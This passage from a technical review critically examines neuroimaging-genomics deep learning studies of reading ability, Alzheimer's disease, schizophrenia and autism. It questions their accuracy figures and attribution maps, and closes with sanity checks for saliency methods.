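| Ordinary network on concatenated data, then support vector machine | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.692 |
| Random forest | 0.712 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| Support vector machine | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.679 |
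| Logistic regression | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Decision tree | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.643 |

Fifteen per cent of 342 people is about 51. With a test set of that size, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.75 is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 51) ≈ 0.061

so the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points either way, from 0.63 to 0.87. The network is clearly better than guessing. Its lead over the support vector machine, an older and much simpler method, is 4.2 points, or about two people. Even in the most favourable case, where it classified correctly everyone the simpler method did plus two more, an exact paired test gives p = 0.5.

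Hu and colleagues describe a single split and give no error bars, but their figures can't all come from one test set of 51. They report the accuracy as 0.7501, and a test set needs at least 1,667 people to produce a fraction that rounds to that. The two methods were also not tested on the same mix of people. Accuracy on any one test set is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of each group, and the figures in the table imply that the low-scoring group made up 57% of the test set for gCAM-CCL but 38% for the support vector machine.

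The most likely explanation is that they averaged over several runs. They may also have tested several samples per person, since Wang describes an earlier study in which the laboratory cut each scan into shorter time windows to get more data. Averaging would narrow the margin of error, but less than the same number of independent runs would, because every run draws on the same 342 people. Even if the runs together had tested all 342, the margin would still be about 5 points. Rahman and colleagues repeat in their survey that the network outperformed traditional classifiers, which is true of the reported averages but uncertain in general.

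The comparison doesn't include a network trained on scans alone or on genotypes alone. This omission is a bigger problem for interpreting the map than the missing error bars are. If the predictions depended almost entirely on the scan branch, the genetic branch could have learned very little, and its map would still score some variants higher than others.

### The brain regions

Hu and colleagues made their maps with Guided Grad-CAM and their modified gradients, then applied the selection rule described earlier (above 5% of the maximum in more than 70% of people).

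For the "high" class, few connections passed the threshold, and they centred on three regions at the back of the brain that process visual information: the lingual gyrus, the middle occipital gyrus and the inferior occipital gyrus. These regions had connections to the cuneus, which handles basic visual signals, and to the parahippocampal gyrus, which helps encode and recognise what a person sees. For the "low" class, more connections passed the threshold and no region stood out as a hub. Some of these connections involved temporal-parietal and cingulate regions that tend to be less active during demanding tasks.

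From this, Hu and colleagues suggest that in high scorers, the three occipital regions activate first, as the person processes "visual and word signals during the WRAT test", and that regions such as the parahippocampal gyrus then carry out more complex encoding. Low scorers may be weaker at activating the regions needed for the task.

Several parts of this interpretation go beyond the data. Participants were scanned while doing the n-back task, not the WRAT, and in this cohort the n-back used geometric pictures rather than words. The claimed sequence is a bigger problem. A correlation over 11.6 minutes doesn't show the order of events, and it has no direction, since r_ij equals r_ji. Even the underlying images, taken every three seconds, are too far apart to show a signal passing from visual cortex to the parahippocampal gyrus, which takes a fraction of a second. The idea that visual processing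 precedes encoding is reasonable, but it comes from earlier neuroscience, and the map adds no evidence for it.

The input contains correlations rather than levels of activity, so a high attribution score also doesn't mean that a region was more active. A connection can get a high attribution score for the "high" class because it is strong in high scorers, or because the network responds to it in combination with other connections. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the occipital connections differed in strength between the two groups, which would have been simple to check.

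They try to judge which map is more trustworthy. They write that sensitivity was lower than specificity, so the network was worse at recognising low scorers and the connections on the low list are probably noisier. But in their results sensitivity was higher, at 0.776 against 0.716 for specificity. With about 25 people per group in a single test set, that gap is one or two people, so it is weak evidence either way.

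### How much detail the map can hold

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose feature maps still have positions. Hu and colleagues do not say which layer they used. The usual choice is the last such layer, where the feature maps here form an 11 by 11 grid for the scan and a row of 15 positions for the genotype.

With 11 cells stretched over 264 regions, each cell spans 264 / 11 = 24 regions in each direction, so one score covers 24 × 24 = 576 entries of the connectivity matrix. Because of the network's filters and downsampling steps, a cell away from the edges depends on a larger patch of 54 by 54 entries, or 2,916 in all. The 33 by 33 layer would give smaller blocks of 64 entries, but these are still coarse.

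Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, which has a value for every entry, gives a result that looks sharp, but only the Grad-CAM map is reliably specific to a class. If guided backpropagation separates "high" from "low" as poorly as it separated "cat" from "dog", the difference between a person's two class maps comes mostly from the Grad-CAM values, of which there are 121 for the scan and 15 for the genotype. The fine detail would then mark connections that affect the output in general.

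The three occipital hubs may then be closer to one finding than to three. Wang's slides on a schizophrenia study from the same laboratory mark the visual network as a single box in the connectivity matrix, so its regions are listed next to each other. If gCAM-CCL used the same order, one or two bright cells could cover most of the visual regions.

The genetic map is coarser still. A position in the 15-position layer draws on 246 consecutive variants:

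- The first filter covers 31 variants, and pooling six neighbouring results widens this to 31 + 5 = 36.
- Each step along the shortened list now equals 6 variants, so the second filter widens the span to 36 + 30 × 6 = 216.
- Pooling six of these results gives 216 + 5 × 6 = 246.

Each position in the map depends on 246 variants, about a third of the 750 in the study. Ordinary stretching divides the variants evenly among the 15 positions, so each position's score is assigned to 50 variants. The first position depends on variants 1 to 246, centred near variant 123, but its score goes to variants 1 to 50. The last position depends on variants 505 to 750, but its score goes to the final 50. The map is therefore off by about 98 variants near both ends. This happens because the genetic branch, unlike the imaging branch, does not pad its input with zeros at the edges.

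### Neighbours in a list

Small square filters suit connectivity matrices poorly because the order of the regions comes from the atlas. *Resting state fMRI functional connectivity-based classification using a convolutional neural network architecture* (Meszlényi, Buza and Vidnyánszky, 2017) instead treats all regions as neighbours, since each has a connection to every other.

Meszlényi and colleagues solved this by changing the shape of the filter. Each filter covers one region's entire row, which is the set of its connections to all 499 regions in their atlas, instead of a small square. A second layer then combines the results across regions. Since each column has its own weight, reordering the regions only reorders the weights, and the network can learn the same functions. They tested this network on 49 older adults, about half of whom had mild memory impairment, and it outperformed two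 networks without convolution. A Grad-CAM map of the first layer would have one score per region. That is less detail than a map of connections appears to offer, but each score would belong to a specific region rather than a block of the atlas.

The order of the regions may not matter much for accuracy. *Deep learning and whole-brain networks for biomarker discovery* (2024) describes a network trained once with the regions in anatomical order and ten times in random orders. The network evidently performed well either way, with a small advantage for the anatomical order (p = 0.09, the lowest value possible with ten random orders).

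This is more reassuring about gCAM-CCL as a classifier than about its map. One test of the map would be to shuffle the 264 regions and retrain the network. Each cell would then cover a different set of 24 by 24 regions, and a connection that had scored high because of its neighbours would have new ones. If the network again got 75% and the lingual and occipital hubs came back, that would be good evidence that it depends on those regions. Hu and colleagues did not report such a test. A simpler check needs no retraining. Each connection is in the matrix twice, but a filter sees different surroundings on the two sides of the diagonal, so the map can give one connection two different scores. Comparing these scores would give some idea of how much the surroundings matter.

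The genetic branch has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues justify it by pointing to convolutional networks for DNA sequences. Looking for one pattern everywhere makes sense in a sequence, because adjacent letters are physically attached and a short pattern, such as a protein binding site, can have the same function wherever it occurs. But the 750 variants are scattered over the genome, and two that are consecutive in the list can be millions of letters apart or on different chromosomes. A filter 31 variants wide will usually take in several unrelated genes.

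### The two variant lists

The selection rule left 45 variants in 32 genes for the "low" class and 51 variants in 31 genes for the "high" class. The low list has five variants in GNG7 and five in MTURN. The high list has five in APP, which encodes the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, and five in CAMK2A, which is important for learning and memory.

Several hits in one gene have other explanations here that are at least as likely as independent confirmation. If the variants are in genomic order, those in the same gene are adjacent and share almost the same Grad-CAM score. Variants in the same gene also correlate through linkage disequilibrium. Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but their threshold of 0.9 leaves many strongly correlated pairs. Some genes also contributed more variants to the 750 than others.

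Five variants are on both lists, one each in ATP1B2, CALM3, FBXW2, PSMD13 and YWHAE. If the lists were random draws from the 750, the expected overlap would be

45 × 51 / 750 ≈ 3.1

and random draws would share five or more about 18% of the time. The overlap is thus about what chance would give. That does not show that the lists are random, because it is hard to say what overlap a good map should produce. A network that relies on a few variants to tell the groups apart might highlight them for both classes, which would give a large overlap. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues kept only positive evidence for each class, and in a network with two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. That would push the overlap towards zero.

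The choice of which letter to count also affects what it means for a gene to be on one list and not the other. Suppose each extra copy of the letter A at some variant raises the network's score for "high". In the simplest case, the variant goes on the high list. If the laboratory had counted the other letter, each extra copy would lower the "high" score and raise the "low" one, so the same variant would go on the low list, even though the people, their DNA and the predictions would be the same.

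Hu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the lists separately. They suggest that genes may give high scorers stronger signalling between neurons and low scorers problems with brain development. Neither list supports this. A variant is on the low list because the "low" score responds to it, which does not mean that low scorers have it more often, and Hu and colleagues do not report how common any listed variant was in each group. They also infer differences in signalling and development from the usual functions of the genes, without measuring either.

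### What Hu and colleagues can fairly claim

The study's strongest result is that a network given a memory-task scan and 750 variants can separate strong readers from weak ones in this cohort well above chance, and roughly as well as simpler methods. The network's score for "high" also seems to depend on a part of the connectivity matrix that includes the occipital regions. This is claim 1 from the first section, that the model's output depends on an input, and it is only moderately supported because the researchers never altered those connections to see whether the predictions changed. The laboratory already had a way to do this. In the earlier study that Wang describes, it blanked out one brain network at a time, such as the visual or the auditory network, and measured how far accuracy fell. The same test on gCAM-CCL would have been coarse, but no coarser than the Grad-CAM map, and easier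 to interpret.

The variant lists support weaker conclusions. At best, they show which stretches of the input list the genetic branch responds to, and without a result for that branch alone, it isn't clear that this response helps prediction. I would treat the genes as a record of what one trained network did, not as candidates for laboratory work.

Claim 2, that the inputs carry any information about reading, is also in doubt. Head movement doesn't seem to be the explanation, since *Ensemble manifold based regularized multi-modal graph convolutional network for cognitive ability prediction* (2021) found no significant relation between movement and WRAT score in this cohort. Ancestry is a more serious possibility, because *ImageNomer* (Orlichenko, Daly and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same laboratory, found that neither connectivity nor variants significantly predicted the score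 within ancestry groups.

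## Studies of Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism

Hu and colleagues did not report how well the genotypes predict on their own, which would help readers judge the list of variants. Dolci and colleagues reported this for a network that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. With genotypes alone, it was right 51% of the time, less often than if it had called everyone healthy. They still ranked the variants using the attribution map from their full network, and used the ranking to discuss how the disease works. Studies of schizophrenia and autism have milder versions of this problem.

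### An Alzheimer's network with most of its data missing

The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private project that has collected scans, memory tests and genotypes from volunteers since 2003. Dolci and colleagues used data from 1,911 participants: 644 healthy people, 332 with Alzheimer's disease, and 935 with mild cognitive impairment, a stage in which memory or thinking has declined but not to the point of dementia. Of those with mild cognitive impairment, 289 later developed dementia (the "converters") and 646 did not.

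Dolci and colleagues trained the network only on patients and healthy people. To predict conversion, they applied the same network to people with mild impairment. They counted a prediction as correct if the network labelled someone who later converted as a patient, or someone who remained stable as healthy.

The network takes three inputs. The structural scan provides a map of grey matter, the tissue that holds most nerve-cell bodies, with about 2.1 million voxels. The functional scan provides the 1,378 distinct correlations among 53 brain areas. The genotype provides 565 variants, which Dolci and colleagues picked from 445,838 because they had p-values below 10⁻⁴ in an Alzheimer's GWAS of more than 1.1 million people. That threshold is 2,000 times looser than the usual one, but only about 45 variants would pass it by chance, so most of the 565 probably mark regions of the genome associated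 with the disease.

All 976 patients and healthy people had a structural scan, but only 387 also had a functional scan and only 405 had genotypes. Only about 63 people (6.5%) had all three. Dolci and colleagues filled the gaps with generators, which are networks trained to produce one kind of data from another. When a functional scan or genotype was missing, a generator produced the 100 features for that branch of the network from the structural scan's 100 features. During training, a second network learned to distinguish generated features from real ones, and converting features to the other kind and back had to roughly reproduce the originals.

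Generating missing features from a structural scan is more plausible for functional scans than for genotypes, since nobody can read a genotype off a brain scan. The average error was 0.065 for functional features and 0.506 for genetic ones, although the two may not be on the same scale. About 59% of the people had genetic features that were generated from their structural scans, and generated features cannot contain information that the scan lacked.

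The missing data were also related to diagnosis. Half the healthy people had functional scans, but only a fifth of the patients did. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, 40% of those who stayed stable had functional scans, compared with 8% of those who later developed Alzheimer's disease. If generated features differ at all from real ones, the network could detect which scans were missing and use that to predict diagnosis.

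The table compares each accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always predicting the larger group. The rates are based on the assumption that Dolci and colleagues tested each simpler network only on people who had the data it uses.

| Data used | Patients vs healthy: accuracy | Majority rate | Conversion: accuracy | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural scan | 0.883 | 0.66 | 0.638 | 0.69 |
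| Functional connectivity | 0.853 | 0.83 | 0.692 | 0.92 |
| Variants | 0.514 | 0.62 | 0.522 | 0.57 |
| Structural scan and connectivity | 0.890 | 0.83 | 0.753 | 0.92 |
| Structural scan and variants | 0.864 | 0.62 | 0.643 | 0.57 |
| All three, with gaps filled | 0.926 | 0.66 | 0.711 | 0.69 |

The full network is clearly good at recognising Alzheimer's disease, but most of that ability comes from the structural scan, which gives an accuracy of 0.883 by itself. The full network is about four points more accurate, a difference of roughly eight people in the test set of 195. Dolci and colleagues also compared the network with a random forest, but the forest scored 0.663, almost exactly the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so outperforming it is weak evidence of the network's ability.

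Some of the four points may not be real. Dolci and colleagues trained the generators before the main network, on people from the same group, and then reshuffled the main network's training and test sets five times. Unless they retrained the generators after each reshuffle, they had already trained them on some of the test participants. The conversion results don't have this problem, because the training data included nobody with mild impairment.

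In predicting conversion, the network using all three types of data had an accuracy of 0.711, only two percentage points above a rule that always answers "stable". Accuracy understates the network's performance, since it found 61% of the converters and that rule would find none. The network using only the two kinds of scan scored higher, at 0.753, which Dolci and colleagues acknowledge as an exception to the advantage of using all three. However, its result varied widely between runs, and 92% of the people who had both scans stayed stable, so the comparison doesn't show which network is better.

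### Hippocampus, sensorimotor connections and opposite signs

Dolci and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the full network. In the structural maps, the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure involved in emotion, had the strongest scores in all four groups. They also compared the scans directly and found that grey matter in these two regions differed strongly between groups. This difference is good evidence for claim 2, that the inputs carry information about the disease, and it makes the map believable. Shrinkage of the hippocampus is an established sign of Alzheimer's disease, so the finding is more useful as a check on the network than as a discovery.

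The connectivity maps match earlier research less closely. Connections within the sensorimotor network, which handles touch and movement, made up 53% of the high-scoring connections in healthy people and 38% in patients. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease mainly to the default-mode network, a set of regions more active at rest, but none of the high-scoring connections were within that network. Dolci and colleagues note that many patients have movement problems, which could explain the sensorimotor result. Head movement in the scanner could also explain it.

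The patients' connectivity map is also based on very few people. Only 66 patients had functional scans, so a random fifth of the data would include about 13 of them. A person without a functional scan has no connections to score, and Dolci and colleagues averaged scores only from people the network classified correctly.

Many inputs had opposite signs in the two classes. The hippocampus scored positive in healthy people and negative in patients, and the strongest sensorimotor connections were the same in converters and stable people, with the signs reversed. This is probably arithmetic, since the network's two output probabilities add up to 1. For any one person and baseline,

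IG_j(patient) = −IG_j(healthy)

The pattern suggests that Dolci and colleagues computed each person's attributions for that person's own class. If so, an input that affects everyone's output in the same way will be positive in one group's map and negative in the other's, and the two maps will show nearly the same information with opposite signs.

Dolci and colleagues take a negative attribution score in patients to suggest reduced grey matter or weaker connectivity. With a baseline of zero, a negative score for grey matter means that more tissue there would lower the network's "patient" output. The score describes how the network responds to grey matter, and it could be negative even in a patient whose hippocampus is a normal size.

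The mistake matters more for the visual network. Its connections had negative attribution scores in people with stable impairment and positive scores in patients. Dolci and colleagues infer that connectivity falls early in the disease and then rises above normal, perhaps to compensate for damage. But the stable group's map explains the "healthy" output and the patients' map explains the "patient" output, so the signs would reverse even if connectivity never changed. When they examined the connectivity values directly, the healthy and stable groups generally had stronger connections, which is hard to reconcile with raised connectivity in patients.

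They also report that converters' maps resemble patients' maps, and that stable people's maps resemble those of healthy people. Averaging only correct classifications makes this almost inevitable, because a correctly classified converter is someone the network labelled a patient. The average leaves out the 39% of converters whom the network labelled healthy. Testing whether scores differ significantly between groups, as Dolci and colleagues did, has the same weakness, because the selection itself creates part of the difference.

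### What a map of uninformative variants can mean

The variant maps had the same reversal of signs. The genes with high-scoring variants included APOE, CLU, PICALM and BIN1, all well known in Alzheimer's research, and a gene-set enrichment test pointed to processes such as transport within cells. But the genetic branch alone scored only 0.514 for diagnosis and 0.522 for conversion. Training gave extra weight to errors on the smaller group, which can push accuracy below the majority rate, so these scores are about what guessing would produce.

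The variants are not to blame. Dolci and colleagues list how many copies of the APOE variant E4 the people in each group had. Among the 405 with genotypes, 103 of the 152 patients had at least one copy, and 189 of the 253 healthy people had none. A rule that calls every carrier a patient would therefore have been right for

(103 + 189) / 405 ≈ 72%

of them. A network with 565 variants did 21 points worse than a rule that uses one gene. Since APOE was among the genes with high-scoring variants, the network had at least some of the relevant information and failed to use it. The likeliest reason is overfitting, with more variants than people.

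A genetic variant that doesn't predict Alzheimer's disease by itself can still help a network predict it from a brain scan. Suppose a variant gives some people a smaller hippocampus from birth but has nothing to do with the disease. It would be equally common in patients and healthy people, but a network that also has the scan could use it to tell a hippocampus that was always small from one that has shrunk. An attribution map that gave the variant a high score would accurately reflect how the network makes its predictions, even though it would be wrong to call it an Alzheimer's variant.

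The genetic branch may also have learned more when Dolci and colleagues trained it together with the others, but the accuracies give little evidence of this. The network that used structural scans and genetic variants reached an accuracy of 0.864, against 0.883 for the one that used structural scans alone, though the two networks used data from different sets of people.

The simplest way to test whether the network makes useful predictions from the variants is to randomly swap genotypes among the test participants who have real ones, leave their scans unchanged and run the network again. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network isn't making useful predictions from the variants. A more specific test swaps genotypes only among people with the same diagnosis. Each variant then stays as common among patients as before, so any drop in accuracy must come from breaking the match between a person's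 variants and their scan. A random fifth of 405 is only about 81 people, so researchers would need to repeat the swaps over several splits to detect a small drop.

A second test is to retrain the whole network on swapped genotypes and compare it with the original on the same test participants, to see whether real genotypes improve accuracy at all. The easiest test needs no new runs. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so Dolci and colleagues could add up the 565 variant scores for each person and compare the total with the totals for the two scans. If the variant scores were all tiny, the top 35% would still pass the percentile cut-off, because Dolci and colleagues set a separate one for each kind of data.

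### A second network on the same cohort

*R-GenIMA* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also used ADNI but reached different conclusions. It adapts a large language model to take 109 brain regions as separate image inputs and the genotype as text. The genotype covers 1,079 variants from 105 genes that the team chose from earlier Alzheimer's research. The model sorts people into four groups: normal, worried about their memory but normal on tests, mildly impaired, and Alzheimer's disease. Its maps use attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each input reaches the output.

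Accuracy was 95.6% with scans and genotypes, and 81% with genotypes alone. The results for each group imply a test set of 407 people, 53% of whom had mild impairment, so guessing mild impairment every time would be right far less often than 81%. The 81% is hard to believe, because people move from normal to impaired while their genotype stays the same, and because the four-way task is harder than the one on which Dolci and colleagues got 51%. ADNI scans its volunteers repeatedly, so one possible explanation is that visits by the same person fell into both the training and test sets. A flexible model could then match that person's variants to the diagnosis in the training data.

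For Alzheimer's disease, Zhao and colleagues found the most stable attention in the left cerebellar cortex, left thalamus, left caudate, right insula and right transverse temporal cortex, but not in the hippocampus. They kept only regions that appeared in more than half of 1,000 random resamples, so the list doesn't depend on chance in which people they averaged. They cite research linking each region to the disease, as Dolci and colleagues did for the hippocampus. Both maps could be faithful to their networks, since two accurate networks can rely on different regions, but the two papers give quite different impressions of where the disease is visible.

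### Schizophrenia: overlapping data, different variants

Maps can be compared more closely across three schizophrenia studies from 2024. All three include participants from FBIRN, a US brain-imaging project, and use genetic variants selected from the results of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that runs GWAS of mental illness. Vince Calhoun, who also worked on the Alzheimer's study by Dolci and colleagues, was a senior researcher on all three, so similarities between them are not fully independent.

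*Imaging-genomic spatial-modality attentive fusion for studying neuropsychiatric disorders* (Rahaman, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used data from 162 people with schizophrenia and 275 without. The inputs were 30 measures of brain structure, 1,378 brain connections and 1,280 genetic variants from 108 stretches of the genome linked to the disorder. A separate branch of the network turned each type of input into 100 features, and an attention layer multiplied each of the 300 features by a weight between 0 and 1.

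The study reports 94.1% accuracy, which is inconsistent with its other figures. The network identified only 60.1% of the patients, who made up 37% of the sample. Missing the other 39.9% means misclassifying about 15% of all participants, so accuracy can't exceed about 85%. Only 82.9% of the people it labelled as patients were patients, and these false positives lower accuracy to about 81%. Accuracy could reach 94.1% only if patients made up less than 15% of the test sets, and random splits would not average that over 50 runs.

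Rahaman and colleagues also trained the network on two of their three source datasets and tested it on the third, which is a much better check than a random split. Accuracy was between 90% and 93%, but the network again identified fewer than 60% of the patients, so the same doubt applies.

The attention weights belong to the 300 combined features, each of which can mix many connections or variants. Scoring single inputs takes another step, for which Rahaman and colleagues give no formula. They then used a clustering method to find groups of people and inputs with high scores. One cluster, with 30 patients and 21 healthy people, included three variants that map to four genes: CSMD1, AKT3, MOB4 and HSPE1. They note that earlier research had linked all four genes to schizophrenia. But all 1,280 variants came from stretches of DNA already linked to schizophrenia, so three variants picked at random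 would also have mapped to genes with such links.

The structural findings have better support. Attention was highest for the caudate, insula, temporal pole and supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. The measures for all but the temporal pole also differed between patients and healthy people in a t-test. This direct comparison is stronger evidence than high attention, as it was for the hippocampus in the Alzheimer's study.

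Kanyal, Mazumder and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal deep learning from imaging genomic data for schizophrenia classification*, used LRP to choose inputs for another model. They had data from 219 patients and 273 healthy people. They trained one network on brain connections and another on 4,943 genetic variants, then kept the 249 connections and 100 variants with the highest LRP scores. A model built from decision trees made the final prediction from these and 1,024 structural features. The LRP scores therefore describe the two networks, and the decision trees may depend on other inputs among those selected.

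The final model was 79.0% accurate, compared with 75.3% using only the chosen connections and 57.1% using only the 100 variants. Always answering "healthy" would be 55.5% accurate. The variants' small gain over that baseline may come from differences between the source datasets rather than from schizophrenia. Patients were 52% of the participants in one dataset and 39% of those in the other two combined, so guessing from the dataset alone would be right 57.3% of the time. Genotypes can indicate which dataset a person came from if the volunteers' ancestry or the genotyping chips differed between datasets.

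Training a new model on the selected inputs is a sensible way to test a map, but it needs a comparison, such as a model trained on 249 connections chosen at random or by a t-test. Kanyal and colleagues don't report one. The test is also valid only if they repeated the LRP selection inside each round of cross-validation. If they selected once from all participants' data, the test participants' diagnoses influenced which inputs the final model received, and its reported accuracy is too high.

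The four top variants Kanyal and colleagues found were rs217289, rs217290, rs217291 and rs3798869. The first three have consecutive catalogue numbers and are probably close together on the genome, so linkage disequilibrium could mean they reflect a single association. Kanyal and colleagues say the four support earlier GWAS results, but all 4,943 variants they analysed came from regions a GWAS had already identified, so any top variant would have come from one of those regions.

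Shaik, Cherukuri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Imaging Genomics Transformer*, started from a nearly identical set of 4,942 variants and 186 FBIRN participants. Their attention-based network was 86.1% accurate with all the data and 82.3% accurate with connectivity features alone. Joining the genetic features to the connectivity features gave 82.7%, a gain over connectivity alone of less than one correctly classified participant. Variants alone gave 63.6%, while always guessing the larger group would give 56%.

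Shaik and colleagues list rs7643366, rs396911 and rs13429970 as top variants. None is among the four from Kanyal and colleagues or the three from Rahaman and colleagues. Different variants can mark the same region of the genome, so it would be fairer to compare regions. Still, two maps built from almost the same variants and partly the same people share no top variant, yet both teams describe their results as consistent with GWAS. Such consistency is too easy to achieve to distinguish a good variant map from a bad one.

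The brain findings overlap somewhat more. Rahaman and colleagues and Kanyal and colleagues highlight connections involving sensorimotor and subcortical areas, while Shaik and colleagues point to the default-mode and cognitive-control networks. Kanyal and colleagues found their highest scores between sensorimotor and default-mode areas, which partly agrees with Shaik and colleagues. With only seven networks, some overlap is likely by chance.

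### Autism: pathways as inputs, and people with only half the data

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid unstable lists of variants by using 177 biological pathways as the genetic inputs to their cross-attention network, NeuroPathX. This lets tens of thousands of variants contribute without each needing its own input, which suits autism and Alzheimer's disease, where many variants each have a small effect. The team tested the network on 98 autistic and 67 non-autistic people, and on 168 Alzheimer's patients and 270 healthy people from ADNI.

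Accuracy was 64.4% for autism and 82.7% for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 59% and 62% for always guessing the larger group. For autism, the network classified about eight more people correctly than always answering "autistic" would. Even that result may be inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the network's dimensions by a search on the autism data, according to their published reply to peer reviewers. They used the same settings for Alzheimer's disease without further tuning, so that result is less likely to be inflated.

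Wang and colleagues compared NeuroPathX with other fusion methods, but not with a version that uses only scans. This is a serious gap, because the genotype influences only the network's attention weights. If the weights hardly changed from person to person, the network could still diagnose people from their scans, and the matrix would still link pathways to regions. Giving each person someone else's pathway scores would show whether the genotype matters.

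The choice of brain regions also limits what the Alzheimer's map could show. The atlas for the ADNI scans has 68 regions, all in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the hippocampus was not an input. The map does include the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus. The pathways in Wang and colleagues' figure include the lysosome, the cell cycle, cardiac muscle contraction and an immune network in the gut. They describe the pathways they found as consistent with earlier research on each disorder. One reviewer accepted that but asked for deeper biological validation, such as an enrichment analysis.

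Small samples are a problem for all these studies, because few projects collect both scans and genotypes. In *CALM*, Wang, Jacokes and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by training on people who had only scans or only genotypes. The scans came from 1,898 people in one autism project and the genotypes from 2,452 in another. For comparison genotypes, they combined the alleles that each autistic child's parents had not passed on. These "pseudo-controls" have the same ancestry as the children, so differences in ancestry can't explain differences in genotype.

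CALM turns scans and genotypes into short lists of six-part features. It adjusts these features so that those from scans and those from genotypes have similar distributions within the autistic group and within the comparison group. The result is a matrix with a number for each pair of one of 246 brain regions and one of 177 pathways. A large number means that the region and the pathway contribute to the shared features in the same way.

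CALM can find brain regions and genetic pathways that each differ between autistic and non-autistic people, and match them up. Because no one in the data has both brain imaging and genetic data, a match can't show that people with a higher pathway score tend to have differences in the matched region. The two could be unrelated within each group, so a match is weaker than a gene-brain association in the usual sense.

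Wang and colleagues tested CALM on 198 people who had both scans and genotypes. It was 57.2% accurate, compared with 53% for always answering "autistic". The margin of error for a sample this size is about seven percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. CALM's prediction also averages the outputs of one classifier for scans and one for genotypes, without using the matrix directly, so even a high accuracy would not have validated the links between scans and genotypes.

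Unlike most of these studies, they checked the matrix. They trained a version of CALM on people with both kinds of data, and the two matrices correlated at 0.87. Across five training runs on different parts of the data, 72% of the links had an average larger than their standard deviation. If the true links were zero and the runs were independent, we would expect about 9% to meet that threshold.

These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. Any two of the five runs share three quarters of their training data. The matrix's 43,542 entries all come from two smaller tables with a total of 2,538 numbers, so thousands of entries vary together. The two versions of CALM also share most of their design. Repeating both checks with shuffled diagnoses would show how much agreement the design produces by itself.

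### The studies side by side

Comparison with earlier publications is the only check that all seven studies share. Most of the variant lists were almost certain to agree with those publications, because the researchers had chosen the variants from earlier findings about the same disease.

| Study | People | How they chose variants | Map method | Main nominated features | Checks on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
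| Dolci and colleagues | 976 for diagnosis, 935 for conversion | 565 from an Alzheimer's GWAS | Integrated Gradients | Hippocampus, amygdala, sensorimotor connections; APOE, CLU, BIN1 | Group differences in the scans; enrichment; earlier findings |
| Zhao and colleagues | 407 in the test set | 1,079 in 105 Alzheimer's candidate genes | Attention rollout | Cerebellum, insula, thalamus, caudate; APOE, BIN1, CLU, RBFOX1 | Resampling; overlap with GWAS genes; earlier findings |
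| Rahaman and colleagues | 437 | 1,280 from a schizophrenia GWAS | Attention weights, then clustering | Caudate, insula, supplementary motor area; CSMD1, AKT3, MOB4, HSPE1 | Stability across data splits; t-tests on structure; earlier findings |
| Kanyal and colleagues | 492 | 4,943 from schizophrenia GWAS regions | LRP | 249 connections, 100 variants | New classifier trained on the selection; earlier findings |
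| Shaik and colleagues | 186 | 4,942 from schizophrenia GWAS results | Attention weights and a variant of Grad-CAM | Frontal and temporal lobes, default-mode connections; three variants | Earlier findings |
| Wang and colleagues, NeuroPathX | 165 for autism, 438 for Alzheimer's | About 45,000 near genes, grouped into 177 pathways | Cross-attention matrix | Links between pathways and cortical regions | Earlier findings |
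| Wang and colleagues, CALM | 1,898 with scans, 2,452 with genotypes, 198 with both | 44,102, grouped into 177 pathways | Matrix of learned weights | Immune, Wnt signalling and sulfur metabolism pathways; occipital, temporal and parietal regions | Comparison with paired data; five training runs; earlier findings |

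## Tests on brain images with a known answer

Comparing a map with earlier findings can't show whether it is faithful to the network, because the network may rely on an artefact or on something nobody has reported. A better test uses a network for which researchers know the correct map in advance. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests, built from about 45,000 brain scans. Grad-CAM and LRP, which the researchers found to be the most common methods for brain images in two earlier reviews, did badly. Much of the earlier debate was about a weaker test, which checks only whether a map changes when the network does.

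### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map of what a network has learned should change if the learning is undone. They made maps of photographs with a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. They measured how similar the new maps were to the old ones. In a second test, they shuffled the labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

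When the weights became random, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the method behind gCAM-CCL's maps of cognitive ability, hardly changed. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores lost any relation to the original almost at once, but the absolute values still traced the outline of the bird in the photograph. *Sanity Checks* puts the outline down to the method's multiplication by the input, which stays visible even when the gradients are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified during backpropagation are sensitive to randomisation.

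Critics accepted the reasoning but disputed some of the conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that many test photographs contain one object in the centre. A random network may respond to that object too, so a correct map could look much the same before and after training. They placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network was random and only the relevant one after training, so its earlier failure may have come partly from the choice of task.

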